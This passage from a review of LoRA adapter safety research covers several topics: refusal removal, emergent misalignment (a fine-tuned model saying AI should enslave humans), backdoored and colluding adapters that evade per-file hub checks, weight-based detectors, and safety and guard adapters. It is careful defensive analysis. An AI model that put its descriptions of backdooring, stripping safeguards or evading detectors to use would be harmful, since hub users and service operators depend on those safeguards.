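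Sokhansanj tested how well the changes work by giving 50 prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied, at least in part, with an average of 80.0% of the prompts, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified models. Only 3.2% of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense, so removing refusals had not ruined the models. Larger models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones.

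The 80% figure covers some harmless requests, such as one for a poem in praise of Tibetan independence, because Sokhansanj wrote some prompts to test Chinese and European rules, so it isn't the rate at which the models gave dangerous help. He also favoured large and recent models, so the 20 he tested were not a random sample. The most relevant result is that compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as scripts for fraud, rose from almost zero to more than 75%.

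Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, was more worried about the tone of some abliterated models, which cheerfully encouraged users who described violent plans. A model that no longer refuses could encourage a user simply because it is agreeable. It would be a different problem if removing refusals also led the model to suggest harmful acts to users who hadn't asked about them.

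### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues tested something close to this. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but its answers on unrelated subjects also changed. On eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

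The team calls this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow set of bad answers changes behaviour in areas the training never covered. The eight questions are open-ended and easily allow disturbing answers, so the 20% isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

Comparison models trained on secure code didn't show the effect. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for flawed code, for example to use in teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the intent its answers seem to show as well as from their content.

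In one set of experiments, models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned. Models trained on insecure code did become broadly misaligned, but typically still refused explicit harmful requests. Weak refusals and emergent misalignment are therefore separate traits, at least in these experiments, and a test for one can miss the other.

### How small an adapter can carry it

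GPT-4o's weights are private, so the public can't download an adapter for it. Betley and colleagues report that Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, and that up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned. The misalignment appeared in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and increased with model size in every family except Gemma. A single rank-1 LoRA was enough to cause it.

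At rank 1, the matrix A is a single row a, and B is a single column b. The layer computes

Wx + s × b × (a · x)

Here a · x is a single number that measures how closely the input matches the pattern in a. The adapter can therefore shift the layer's output only along one fixed direction, b, by an amount proportional to that number. On one of Llama 3.1 8B's feed-forward matrices, such an adapter would have 18,432 values and take up about 37 KB.

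A low-rank adapter can still be strong. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the rank-1 experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with α set to 256, so s was also 256. After training on risky financial advice, the model gave sharply more misaligned answers to the same eight questions, but it showed no strong sign of misalignment on a standard set of harmful requests. A hub that tested adapters only with harmful requests could pass this one as safe.

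Rao and colleagues then trained the model on safe financial advice, and it seemed to recover after only 40 examples. It stayed aligned even when they trained it on the risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and renewed training on risky advice misaligned the model again. The original misalignment was real in their experiments, but the length result is a good reason to distrust claims that a little safe data permanently cures it.

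In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied where the misalignment appears. They trained LoRAs on Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with bad answers from one of 12 categories, each pairing a topic (medicine, finance or sport) with a task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). Misalignment spread easily between topics but less easily between tasks. An adapter trained on bad medical advice is therefore more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a misleading summary of a medical text.

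Further training on good answers from almost any category brought misalignment close to zero. Rao and colleagues' experience suggests checking whether differences in answer length contributed to this drop.

### Whether adapters are riskier than full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared low-rank LoRA with full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-32B, using the insecure code from Betley and colleagues. LoRA led to 3.4% misaligned answers, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning. They argue that full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn only the coding habit, while a small adapter has less capacity and takes a shortcut by strengthening a general "misaligned persona" that the model already contains.

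This doesn't make full fine-tuning safe. When Drake and Eberstadt trained on bad medical advice, which is openly harmful, full fine-tuning produced misaligned answers more than 20% of the time. The difference between the two methods on insecure code comes from one model family, and some of the results rest on a single training run. The methods were also run with different learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the weights.

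Drake and Eberstadt also transferred the persona between two models that shared only their pre-training. They extracted the persona's direction from the first model's internal activity and added it to the second's. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when they added a random direction. The effect is small, but it suggests that models with the same pre-training represent this trait in similar ways. An adapter that strengthens the persona in one such model might therefore strengthen it in others, although Drake and Eberstadt did not test a transferred adapter.

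A trait can even spread without anyone sharing weights. Askin and colleagues misaligned a model, then used it to teach a copy of the original using only harmless prompts. The student became misaligned too, even when it wrote all the answers and the teacher only supplied a probability for each word. Someone could pass on a trait this way by using a model with a bad adapter to train another model built on the same base, and a search of the second model's weights for the adapter might find nothing.

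### Safeguards lost through ordinary training and merging

Drake and Eberstadt cite several studies in which further training on narrow or apparently benign material eroded a model's safeguards. One explanation, which Rao and colleagues also cite, is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. If so, any training that changes how a model begins its answers could weaken its refusals, whatever the subject. An adapter for a harmless skill could therefore weaken refusals without its creator intending it and without any warning on its page.

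Merging can weaken safeguards too, and simple arithmetic shows why the result depends on the models involved. Let W be the pre-trained weights and R the change that taught the model to refuse. Averaging two fine-tuned siblings that both contain R gives

½(W + R + F₁) + ½(W + R + F₂) = W + R + ½F₁ + ½F₂

R survives at full strength. But averaging the instruction-tuned model with the plain base gives

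½(W + R) + ½W = W + ½R

Halving the change doesn't necessarily halve the refusals, because a model's behaviour isn't proportional to its weights. An uncensored parent has a similar effect to the plain base, since its weights cancel some or all of R. F₁ and F₂ can also counteract R if the fine-tuning accidentally weakened refusals.

Several experiments are consistent with this. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), merges of task-specific models from aligned bases complied with almost no directly harmful requests. By contrast, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models with their own bases and found that scores on a test of toxic language fell towards the bases' level as the bases' share increased. Scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed, presumably because both parents had the same knowledge. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes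 a few subtler failures in plain merges, where an answer passed a toxicity filter but was less safe than the safest parent's.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* argues that merging with a public base creates no new risk, because anyone can already download the base. The argument is reasonable for someone looking for a model without safeguards, but less reassuring for someone who downloads a merge as an ordinary assistant and expects it to refuse what its instruction-tuned parent refused. It also doesn't cover merges with a model deliberately trained to comply.

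Such merges exist on Hugging Face. The most compliant model Sokhansanj tested was a merge, and he found that one of its parents refused more often. Merging can therefore do more than dilute a trait, although it isn't clear from one example which parent or which step was responsible.

### Looking for side effects in downloaded adapters

Sokhansanj tested models that people had uploaded, but only for compliance. The experiments on emergent misalignment used adapters or models that researchers had deliberately trained on bad data. None of these studies measured how often emergent misalignment or accidental loss of safeguards occurs in adapters from a public hub. Most adapter makers presumably don't train on thousands of harmful answers, so the rates from these experiments can't be used to estimate the rates on a hub.

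Users are unlikely to notice a weak effect. At Drake and Eberstadt's rate of 3.4%, someone who asked 50 suitable questions would have an 18% chance of seeing no misaligned answer. Someone who used the adapter only for coding might never ask such a question.

Researchers could measure the problem with the 958 usable LoRAs that Liu and colleagues collected for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. Rao and colleagues used 400 answers per test, 50 for each of the eight questions. Repeating that test on every adapter would take about 383,000 answers. An adapter that gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time would produce about 14 of them in 400. Adding a set of harmful requests would show which adapters weaken refusals. The researchers would also need to test adapters filled with random values for comparison, because Drake and Eberstadt's random directions produced some misaligned answers too.

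## Malicious adapters: hidden behaviour in shared files

An adapter can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, but a maker can also deliberately hide harmful behaviour in an adapter and share it as a useful file. The file may contain program code that runs when someone opens it, or its weights may contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the maker chose. A safe file format keeps such code from running, but it doesn't remove a backdoor from the weights.

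### Harmful code and what hubs scan for

Older model files often use pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and these instructions can call almost any function on the computer. Opening a malicious pickle file can therefore start a program that steals passwords or gives an attacker remote control, before the model produces any output.

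Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to prevent this. A safetensors file lists the name, shape and number format of each matrix, then stores the matrices' numbers. The loading program only copies these numbers into memory and doesn't run any code from the file. Safetensors is now the usual format for LoRAs.

People have uploaded malicious pickle files to Hugging Face. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 models there with harmful code, but it thought researchers might have made at least one of them. A year later ReversingLabs, another security company, found two malicious models that Hugging Face's pickle scanner had not flagged. These reports concern model files in general, but an adapter saved as a pickle file carries the same risk.

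Hugging Face scans uploads for known viruses, suspicious pickle instructions and accidentally published passwords, and Civitai scans for viruses and pickle code. These scans can't find a backdoor, because it consists of ordinary numbers in the adapter's weights.

In *Customization under Fire*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) uploaded backdoored adapters to Civitai and to Liblib, a Chinese hub for image models. They kept the files private and deleted them after the experiments. Every file passed the sites' checks and worked in their online generators. According to the team, the sites moderate the sample pictures and compare file hashes to catch reposted adapters, but don't inspect weights. The experiments didn't cover later rescans or complaints from users. Both companies acknowledged the team's report but gave no detailed plans for a fix.

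### LoRATK: backdoors that survive merging

*LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the earliest study discussed here, tested whether a backdoor in one adapter keeps working when a user adds other adapters. The team trained a mathematics adapter and a coding adapter for Llama-2-7B, and gave each a hidden tendency to mention a particular company in answers about one of its competitors. The table shows how often the company's name appeared in those answers. It never appeared when the adapters were clean.

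| How the team used the infected adapter | Backdoor in the mathematics adapter | Backdoor in the coding adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 92.5% | 85% |
| Merged with the clean adapter for the other skill | 80% | 55% |
| On Llama-2-chat, a sibling model | 60% | 15% |

A second backdoor made answers about a politician more negative. On a scale where 100 is most positive, the infected mathematics adapter lowered the score from 76 to 32. When it was merged with the clean coding adapter, the score was 45, compared with 78 for a merge of two clean adapters.

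The malicious adapters kept their advertised skills. On a set of mathematics questions, the model scored 27.7% without an adapter, 30.2% with the clean adapter, and 29.9% with the adapter containing the company-name backdoor. A user who tested only mathematics would have had no reason to suspect the backdoor.

Hongyi Liu and colleagues merged the adapters by adding their thin matrices separately, as LoraHub does, but without reducing either adapter's strength. Their test therefore shows that a clean adapter's changes don't necessarily disrupt a backdoor, but not whether the backdoor would survive if LoraHub gave the infected adapter a small coefficient.

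The results on Llama-2-chat suggest that a backdoor, like a skill, transfers better when the adapter is compatible with the new model. The mathematics adapter still improved the chat model's mathematics, and its backdoor worked in 60% of cases. The coding adapter lowered the chat model's coding score even without the backdoor, which worked in only 15% of cases when added. Two adapters are too few to establish a rule, but an adapter that fits a sibling model badly will probably spread its backdoor less reliably.

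*LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the project, explains why attackers might choose adapters. People rarely use a complete language model from an unknown publisher, so a backdoor in one would reach few users. They may be more willing to try an unknown adapter on a base model they already trust.

### Backdoored image adapters

In *When LoRA Betrays* (February 2026), Lyu, Xu and colleagues built image adapters that work normally until the prompt contains a certain phrase. When the phrase appeared, adapters disguised as art styles produced nudity, violence or other harmful content in 75% to 88% of images, depending on the style and the type of content. Adapters disguised as tools for drawing an object were more reliable, producing the attacker's chosen object instead in 99.8% of images on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL.

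A single backdoor had little effect on normal use. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the backdoored object adapter scored 31.4 on a standard measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, compared with 32.4 for a clean one. Loading four backdoored adapters together caused a larger loss. The score fell to 27.3 for object adapters and 23.4 for style adapters, and the style backdoors' success rate dropped from 81.4% to 65.5%.

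In their study of image hubs, published in June, Chen and colleagues made backdoored versions of popular Civitai adapters with two kinds of hidden behaviour. In one, an ordinary word in the prompt adds a brand's logo or a fraudulent web link to the picture. In the other, a secret phrase triggers sexual or bloody images. Across 20 combinations of adapter and behaviour, the attack succeeded in 85% to 100% of images.

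The team made all the adapters on DreamShaper, a derivative of Stable Diffusion 1.5, then tried two of them on three other checkpoints in Civitai's generator. The hidden logo or link appeared in 94% to 100% of the images meant to trigger it. One file can therefore backdoor several separately maintained checkpoints, at least within one base family.

The backdoors also survived five merges in a row with a 100% success rate. The merges probably diluted the backdoored adapter very little, as would happen if each one added the new adapter at full strength instead of averaging the two files. Five rounds of averaging would have left the backdoored adapter at 1/32 of its strength. In a separate test of three of the four behaviours, the success rate was close to zero at half strength and passed 90% at full strength. When the team gave a clean adapter one and a half times the weight of the backdoored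 one, the success rate for sexual images fell to 46%.

The backdoors were not always well hidden. The fraudulent link almost never appeared in ordinary pictures, but the logo appeared in 8% to 24% of them, depending on the generation method. Users would probably notice a logo that appeared so often, though they might mistake it for a random fault.

### Adapters that are harmful only in combination

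A maker can also divide a hidden behaviour between two files. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, March 2026) described two language-model adapters, one for writing in Shakespeare's style and one for mathematics. Each was harmless alone, but together they stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, even without a special phrase in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, that produced a harmful answer.

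| Model | No adapter | Style adapter | Mathematics adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.1 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 | 10.5 | 4.0 | 68.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.6 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 60.5 |

On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, each adapter scored 0% alone and the pair scored 98% to 100%. But Ding had trained the adapters on other requests from AdvBench, so HarmBench better indicates how the pair would handle unfamiliar requests. The percentages also depend on which classifier judges the responses. Those in the table come from HarmBench's classifier, while a more sensitive one put the pairs at 90% to 95% and the unmodified models at 25% to 32%.

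The pair barely affected the models' general ability. Scores on MMLU's exam questions fell by less than one point for Gemma and Llama and rose slightly for Qwen.

Two harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. As a simplified example, suppose a model refuses a request whenever some internal score is above 5, the score for a harmful request is normally 10, and each of two adapters lowers it by 3. With either adapter alone, the score is 7 and the model still refuses, but with both it is 4 and the model complies. A tester who looked only at refusals would not notice the drop from 10 to 7.

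That explanation is incomplete, because replacing either adapter with another that weakens refusals did not produce the same strong effect. Ding combined each of the two adapters with an ordinary coding adapter on Llama 3 8B, and harmful answers stayed at 16.4% with the style adapter and 4.3% with the mathematics adapter. The coding adapter alone raised harmful answers from 5.6% to 16.0%, another example of an ordinary adapter accidentally weakening a safeguard.

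*LoRango* (September 2026) applies the idea to image models with a pair of adapters. One adds a faint signal to the model's internal activity, and the other changes the image when that signal is present. Each works as an ordinary adapter on its own, but when used together they replace the subject, change the style or material, or disrupt the scene, whatever the user asked for.

The matched pair succeeded in 98.7% of images on SDXL and 97.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 2.8% to 4.6% for either file alone. Mismatched files from four pairs triggered the behaviour in 0.5% of cases. The pairs still worked in at least 95% of images on RealVisXL, a derivative of SDXL, without retraining.

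The evidence for newer image models is thin. The pair succeeded in 95% of images on Stable Diffusion 3 and 80% on FLUX.1-schnell, but each figure comes from only 20 images, so the true rate on FLUX.1-schnell could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. When rerun in the same experiment, Lyu and colleagues' single-file attack reached 90% on SDXL but only 20% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 25% on FLUX. An attack that works on one design may need substantial changes to work on another.

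### Why hubs can't check every pair

A hub that tests each adapter alone needs 1,000 tests for 1,000 adapters. The same adapters form

1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs

Suppose there are 1,000 adapters, each test uses 100 prompts, and one machine answers one prompt per second. Testing each adapter alone takes about 28 hours, while testing every pair takes about 578 days. Each new upload adds at least 1,000 more pairs. Ding points out that an attacker could also divide the behaviour among more than two adapters. With 1,000 adapters, there are about 166 million groups of three to test.

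Adapters for different base models don't need to be tested as a pair, but many pairs remain. Researchers collected 958 usable LoRAs for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct alone, and these form 458,403 pairs.

A hub doesn't have to test every pair, though, because people use very few of them. Only 1.6% of the records from Alibaba's image service combined several adapters. A service that loads adapters for its users could test each combination when someone first requests it. An attacker needs people to load both files, and Ding suggests that the files' pages might recommend using the two together. A hub could test recommended pairs first.

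A hub could also test several adapters at once. *LoRango* found that its pairs still worked in at least 87% of images with four unrelated adapters loaded. A group of six adapters contains 15 pairs, so a hub could in principle cover all 499,500 pairs with as few as 33,300 groups. Ordinary prompts would be enough, because these attacks don't depend on a secret phrase. But combining six adapters may distort the images even when none is malicious, which would make the results harder to interpret. None of these measures protects someone who combines downloaded files at home.

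### Detectors that read an adapter's weights

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) notes that testing a single adapter with prompts takes more work as the number of prompts grows, and that at least some of the prompts must resemble the unknown trigger. Lyu and colleagues suggest looking for common phrases whose meaning changes sharply with the adapter loaded. They saw such a change with their own backdoored adapter but didn't measure how often the method would miss a backdoor or raise a false alarm.

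Several teams have therefore built detectors that examine an adapter's weights without running the model. The detector in *PEFTGuard* (2024) learns from examples of clean and backdoored adapters. It correctly classified 98.3% to 100% of adapters for Llama-2-7B, depending on the attack.

More recent detectors use simple statistics. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) calculates five numbers for each of the four attention matrices that an adapter changes. Its detector used these 20 numbers to correctly classify all the test adapters for three models with two to three billion weights. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports that measures of the size of the weight change perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

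A detector that scores perfectly on a laboratory's own adapters may do worse on a hub. If one team trains all the adapters in a similar way, a backdoor may be the main reason their weight changes differ in size. Public adapters vary for many other reasons. Among the four sound Llama adapters in Aharon and colleagues' audit, the largest weight change was about 15 times the size of the smallest. A detector that relies on size could mistake a harmless adapter with a large weight change for a backdoored one.

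A detector can also miss changes in matrices it doesn't check. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector covers only the attention part of the model, but most of the backdoor in Hongyi Liu and colleagues' mathematics adapter was in the feed-forward part. When the team removed that part of the adapter, the company's name appeared in 35% of answers instead of 92.5%, and the mathematics score did not fall. Training a backdoor may still leave traces in the attention matrices, but this needs testing.

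Chen and colleagues ran the clearest test of a detector on attacks it had not seen in training. They trained the PEFTGuard detector on 200 clean and 200 backdoored image adapters, then tested it on 50 of each. The backdoors had the same target as in training in one test and different targets in the other. The team tried seven versions of the detector that read different attention matrices, one of which labelled every adapter clean. The table shows the best and worst of the other six, with false-alarm rates calculated from the reported accuracy.

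| Version of the detector | Accuracy, familiar targets | False alarms, familiar targets | Accuracy, new targets | False alarms, new targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 84% | 32% | 78% | 44% |
| Worst | 76% | 48% | 62% | 76% |

In tests by Chen and colleagues, all six versions of the detector caught every backdoored adapter, including those with new targets. Every error was a clean adapter that the detector flagged, so the results point to false alarms as its weakness. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that an attacker could probably evade the detector by choosing a new target.

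That many false alarms would make the detector impractical for a hub. Suppose 10 of 10,000 adapters contain backdoors. With a false-alarm rate of 44%, the detector would flag all 10 along with about 4,400 clean adapters. Even a detector that made no mistakes in a test on 100 clean adapters could have a false-alarm rate of about 3%, which would mean about 300 false alarms across the hub. The hub would need a second, more expensive test for the flagged files.

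Checking each file's weights separately may not catch colluding adapters either. Ding scored them with SafeLoRA, an existing defence that compares an adapter's changes with a direction associated with safety training. Most of their scores fell between those of a benign adapter and a harmful one, which were themselves close together.

### How far laboratory results predict the risk

None of the attack papers discussed here reports a weight-level backdoor in an adapter that someone else had published and people were using. The researchers made all the backdoored adapters themselves. This is only weak evidence that hubs contain no such adapters, because the hubs that Chen and colleagues tested don't inspect weights, and users are unlikely to notice a behaviour that stays hidden until a rare phrase appears.

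The high success rates don't measure the risk to an average user, because they apply only after someone has downloaded the adapter, loaded it on a compatible model at sufficient strength, and met the condition that triggers the hidden behaviour. Suppose 1,000 people download a backdoored adapter, 300 use it in a way that keeps the backdoor working, and 5% of those 300 ever type the trigger phrase. Even with a 100% success rate, only 15 people would encounter the hidden behaviour.

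Attackers also need an adapter that people want. *JailbreakLoRA* criticises earlier work for focusing on attack success rates and neglecting the useful skills that lead people to adopt an adapter. It argues that strong performance on several tasks is hard to combine with an effective attack. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that attackers could overcome this difficulty with image adapters. People who compared pictures made with the backdoored and original versions preferred the backdoored version 40% to 60% of the time. In a small trial, harmless-looking variants of popular adapters gained over 100 downloads within 24 hours. The team presents this as a case study, not a prediction of how quickly such files would spread.

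Crude attacks seem to work badly. When Lyu and colleagues trained an ordinary adapter on a mixture of good and bad examples, the backdoor appeared only about 5% of the time. Chen and colleagues also got success rates below 8% from older methods that they adapted to LoRA. This may have limited attacks so far, but it would protect users less if someone released a program that made effective attacks easy, as happened with removing refusals from language models.

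The danger also depends on what the attacker gains. A secret phrase that unlocks sexual images adds little for someone who runs models at home, because adapters for such images are openly available. It matters more to a company whose online generator is supposed to block them. Similarly, a person who wants a language model without refusals can download one that its maker calls uncensored, so colluding adapters mainly threaten organisations that combine downloaded adapters and assume the base model's safeguards still work.

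Hidden advertising, fraudulent links and political bias may be a greater risk to ordinary users, because common words can trigger them and the attacker benefits each time. A common trigger reaches more people, but it also gives them more chances to notice and report the behaviour.

A hub could measure the actual risk by running several detectors on its public adapters and testing the flagged files with prompts. Africa and colleagues collected 63,288 image adapters, so researchers can gather enough files for such a survey. The survey would also have to include checkpoints with merged adapters. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, or further training of all the weights. It is therefore unclear how long a backdoor would last in a merged checkpoint as other people modify it.

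## Safety adapters: whether safeguards spread as capabilities do

A safety adapter is an adapter meant to add or restore a safeguard. Like other adapters, it is small and easy to copy, and it may work on many derivatives of one base model. But people need a reason to load it, and a safeguard often protects someone other than the person running the model.

### Civitai's Safe Helper

In December 2023, 404 Media reported that Civitai's image generator was producing pictures that executives at OctoML, the company that ran it, said "could be categorized as child pornography". Civitai responded the same day with an embedding called Safe Helper (Minor), according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*.

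An embedding works as an invented word in a prompt. A text encoder normally looks up a list of numbers for each piece of a prompt, and an embedding supplies one or more such lists, which its maker found by training. It doesn't change the model's weights.

Safe Helper (Minor) went into the negative prompt, which describes what a picture should not contain. At each step of generation, the model makes one prediction for the ordinary prompt (P) and another for the negative prompt (N). The software combines them as

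N + g × (P − N)

When g is greater than 1, the result lies beyond P, in the direction away from N. The embedding represented childlike features, so the picture moved away from them.

Civitai had also released a milder embedding, Safe Helper, that users could add if they wanted less explicit results. Safe Helper (Minor) was compulsory on the site, where Civitai's software added the embedding whenever it detected a mature theme or keyword in a prompt. An archived copy of the embedding's page from that evening shows over 1.4 million images made with it. That is a lot for one day, so Civitai may have begun using the embedding before publishing the page.

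Some users asked in reviews why the embedding was appearing in their images. One thought it looked "a little shady" because the page named no author. OctoML's new filter, which blocked all nudity, drew more direct complaints. Civitai told users to complain to OctoML and looked for another supplier, and OctoML ended the relationship. Civitai imposed a narrow safeguard but resisted a broad one that blocked content many of its users wanted.

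The compulsory embedding didn't apply to people who ran models at home, because their software uses only the negative prompt they give it. Civitai published the file so that they could add it themselves, but anyone who wanted to generate illegal images could leave it out. The file's description, preserved on the Chinese hub Tusi, says it also helps prevent people from generating such images by accident.

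A Hugging Face page called *InjectableResource* hosts copies of three embeddings that Civitai added to users' prompts, with a warning that they affect reproducibility. Some people may therefore have wanted these safeguards because they needed the same embeddings to recreate a Civitai picture exactly.

Civitai made the embedding Safe Helper (Minor) for Stable Diffusion 1.5. It could work on derivatives that kept a similar text encoder, but SDXL has a second text encoder that would need its own embedding vectors. Civitai did not say how often the embedding worked.

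### Adapters that add or restore refusals

Fine-tuning and merging can weaken a language model's refusals, and an adapter could in principle put them back. Let R be the change that taught a model to refuse. If later fine-tuning added a skill F but removed a fraction c of R, the weights are

W + (1 − c)R + F

An adapter that reproduces R at strength s turns this into

W + (1 − c + s)R + F

A model that lost 60% of R needs a strength of 0.6. On a sibling that lost nothing, the same setting gives 1.6R, which could make the model refuse harmless requests. This is only a rough guide, but it shows why one setting may not suit every derivative.

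In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025), Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple trained a LoRA for Zephyr-7B, a chat model without explicit safety training, on human judgments of which answers were more helpful or less harmful. The model's score on StrongREJECT, a test of how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, fell from 0.58 to 0.04.

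The adapter also made Zephyr worse at ordinary tasks. Zephyr's score on MMLU's exam questions fell from 51.2 to 46.0, and its conversation score fell by about 10%. Users would get the weaker model on every question, including harmless ones.

This experiment added refusals to a model that had few, which differs somewhat from restoring them to a model that has lost them. Askin and colleagues came closer to a repair when they nearly eliminated emergent misalignment by training on good answers, but they retrained each model instead of sharing one adapter file. Krishna and colleagues tested their LoRA only on Zephyr, not on models derived from it. Skill adapters often keep part of their effect on a sibling model, so a refusal adapter may too.

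### Adapters that check prompts and answers

Many companies use a separate guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. A guard the size of Llama Guard needs as much memory as a second chat model, which is impractical on a phone.

*LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues at Samsung, 2024) uses one model both to answer users and to check text for harm. The adapter is off while the model writes an answer. To check a text, the software switches the adapter on and replaces the part of the model that predicts words with a small layer that estimates the probability of harm. Because the team never merges the adapter into the model, the chat answers stay exactly the same.

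The table gives results on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot. A guard scores high when it flags most of the toxic texts and few harmless ones, and a perfect score is 1.

| Guard | Extra weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, not trained on ToxicChat | 6.7 billion | 0.63 |
| Llama Guard, fully fine-tuned on ToxicChat | 6.7 billion | 0.81 |
| T5-large, fine-tuned on ToxicChat | 738 million | 0.89 |
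| LoRA-Guard on TinyLlama 1.1B | 4.5 million | 0.88 |
| LoRA-Guard on Llama 2 7B | 4.2 million | 0.91 |
| LoRA-Guard on Llama 3 8B | 3.4 million | 0.90 |

The comparison with Llama Guard isn't entirely fair, because LoRA-Guard's scores are based on both the prompt and the answer, while Llama Guard's appear to be based on the prompt alone. LoRA-Guard still uses far less memory.

LoRA-Guard was less reliable on unfamiliar material. Adapters trained on ToxicChat scored about 0.80 on a moderation dataset from OpenAI, nearly as high as adapters trained on that dataset, but those trained on OpenAI's data scored only 0.19 to 0.39 on ToxicChat. Part of the drop may be because ToxicChat includes jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

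Elesedy and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each chat model and did not test any of them on derivatives of those models. A poor fit would be harder to notice in a guard adapter than in a style adapter, because a badly matched guard still produces a plausible-looking score instead of a strange picture.

Adapters can also modify an existing guard. *AEGIS* (2024) trained rank-16 LoRAs on Llama Guard with 11,000 examples to make it follow a different list of prohibited content. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes the two resulting guards, "Defensive" and "Permissive". Organisations with different rules could share one guard and each use their own adapter. IBM has also released checking adapters for its Granite language models.

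### Safeguards that run beside the model

LoRA-Guard saves memory but not computing time. Krishna and colleagues point out that a LoRA changes the model's internal activity, so the software has to run the whole model again to check a text. They propose a small network that runs beside the main model and reads its activity at every layer without changing it. This network adds less than 1% to the computation, compared with 100% for a guard the size of the main model.

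The team compared such checkers on four tasks, including finding statements in a summary that the source text doesn't support. On that task, where guessing would score 0.5, the side network for Qwen2.5 7B and a full-size guard trained with LoRA both scored 0.88. A separate guard as small as the side network scored 0.61. On Mistral and Gemma, the full-size guard scored slightly higher than the side network.

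A side network can also change the answer. Before choosing each word, a language model gives every candidate a score. The software mixes the main model's scores with the side network's:

λ × main model's score + (1 − λ) × side network's score

Suppose the main model gives "Sure" a score of 4 and "Sorry" a score of 1, while the side network gives them 0 and 5. If these are the only possible first words, the model begins with "Sure" 95% of the time at λ = 1, 27% of the time at λ = 0.5 and less than 1% of the time at λ = 0. An operator can adjust λ without retraining.

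Krishna and colleagues then used a checker to control λ. If the checker classified a prompt as safe, λ was 1 and the main model answered alone. Otherwise, the safety network took over. In the table, the second safety network consists of retrained copies of Zephyr's last two layers. Higher scores are better except on StrongREJECT.

| Version of Zephyr | Conversation (MT-Bench) | MMLU | StrongREJECT | Safe responses on JailbreakBench |
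|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 7.07 | 51.2 | 0.58 | 15% |
| Safety LoRA, always on | 6.37 | 46.0 | 0.04 | 66% |
| Checker and small side network | 6.89 | 48.7 | 0.04 | 74% |
| Checker and two copied layers | 7.07 | 50.2 | 0.11 | 55% |

The small side network was at least as safe as the LoRA and reduced ordinary ability much less. Most of this advantage came from leaving harmless prompts alone. Without the checker, the best setting of the same network reduced the StrongREJECT score by only 45% and still lowered the conversation score by 9%. The design therefore depends on the checker, and any harmful prompt the checker misses goes to a model with no safety training.

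These networks learn to read one model's internal activity. The team trained a new one for each base model and did not report tests on fine-tuned derivatives, whose activity would differ. Because the safeguard is separate, a developer can update it without changing the main model, but anyone who has the files can also delete it or set λ to 1.

### Adapters that erase a concept from an image model

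*One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023) introduced the semi-permeable membrane (SPM), a rank-1 adapter that erases a concept from an image model. When a prompt names that concept, the model responds as if it had named something else, or nothing. Training compares the model's own predictions for different prompts, so it needs no pictures. This matters for child abuse material, which developers can't lawfully collect to train an ordinary adapter.

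Civitai published its version of the code with the researchers' original instructions. According to these instructions, one eraser is 1.7 MB, and an eraser trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 works without retraining on version 1.5, DreamShaper and similar community models. Sample pictures show a "cat" eraser from version 1.4 removing cats from images made with Realistic Vision, but they don't show how often an eraser fails. Civitai also lists Pony separately from SDXL as a model to train erasers on, which fits the experience of people who tried SDXL adapters on Pony.

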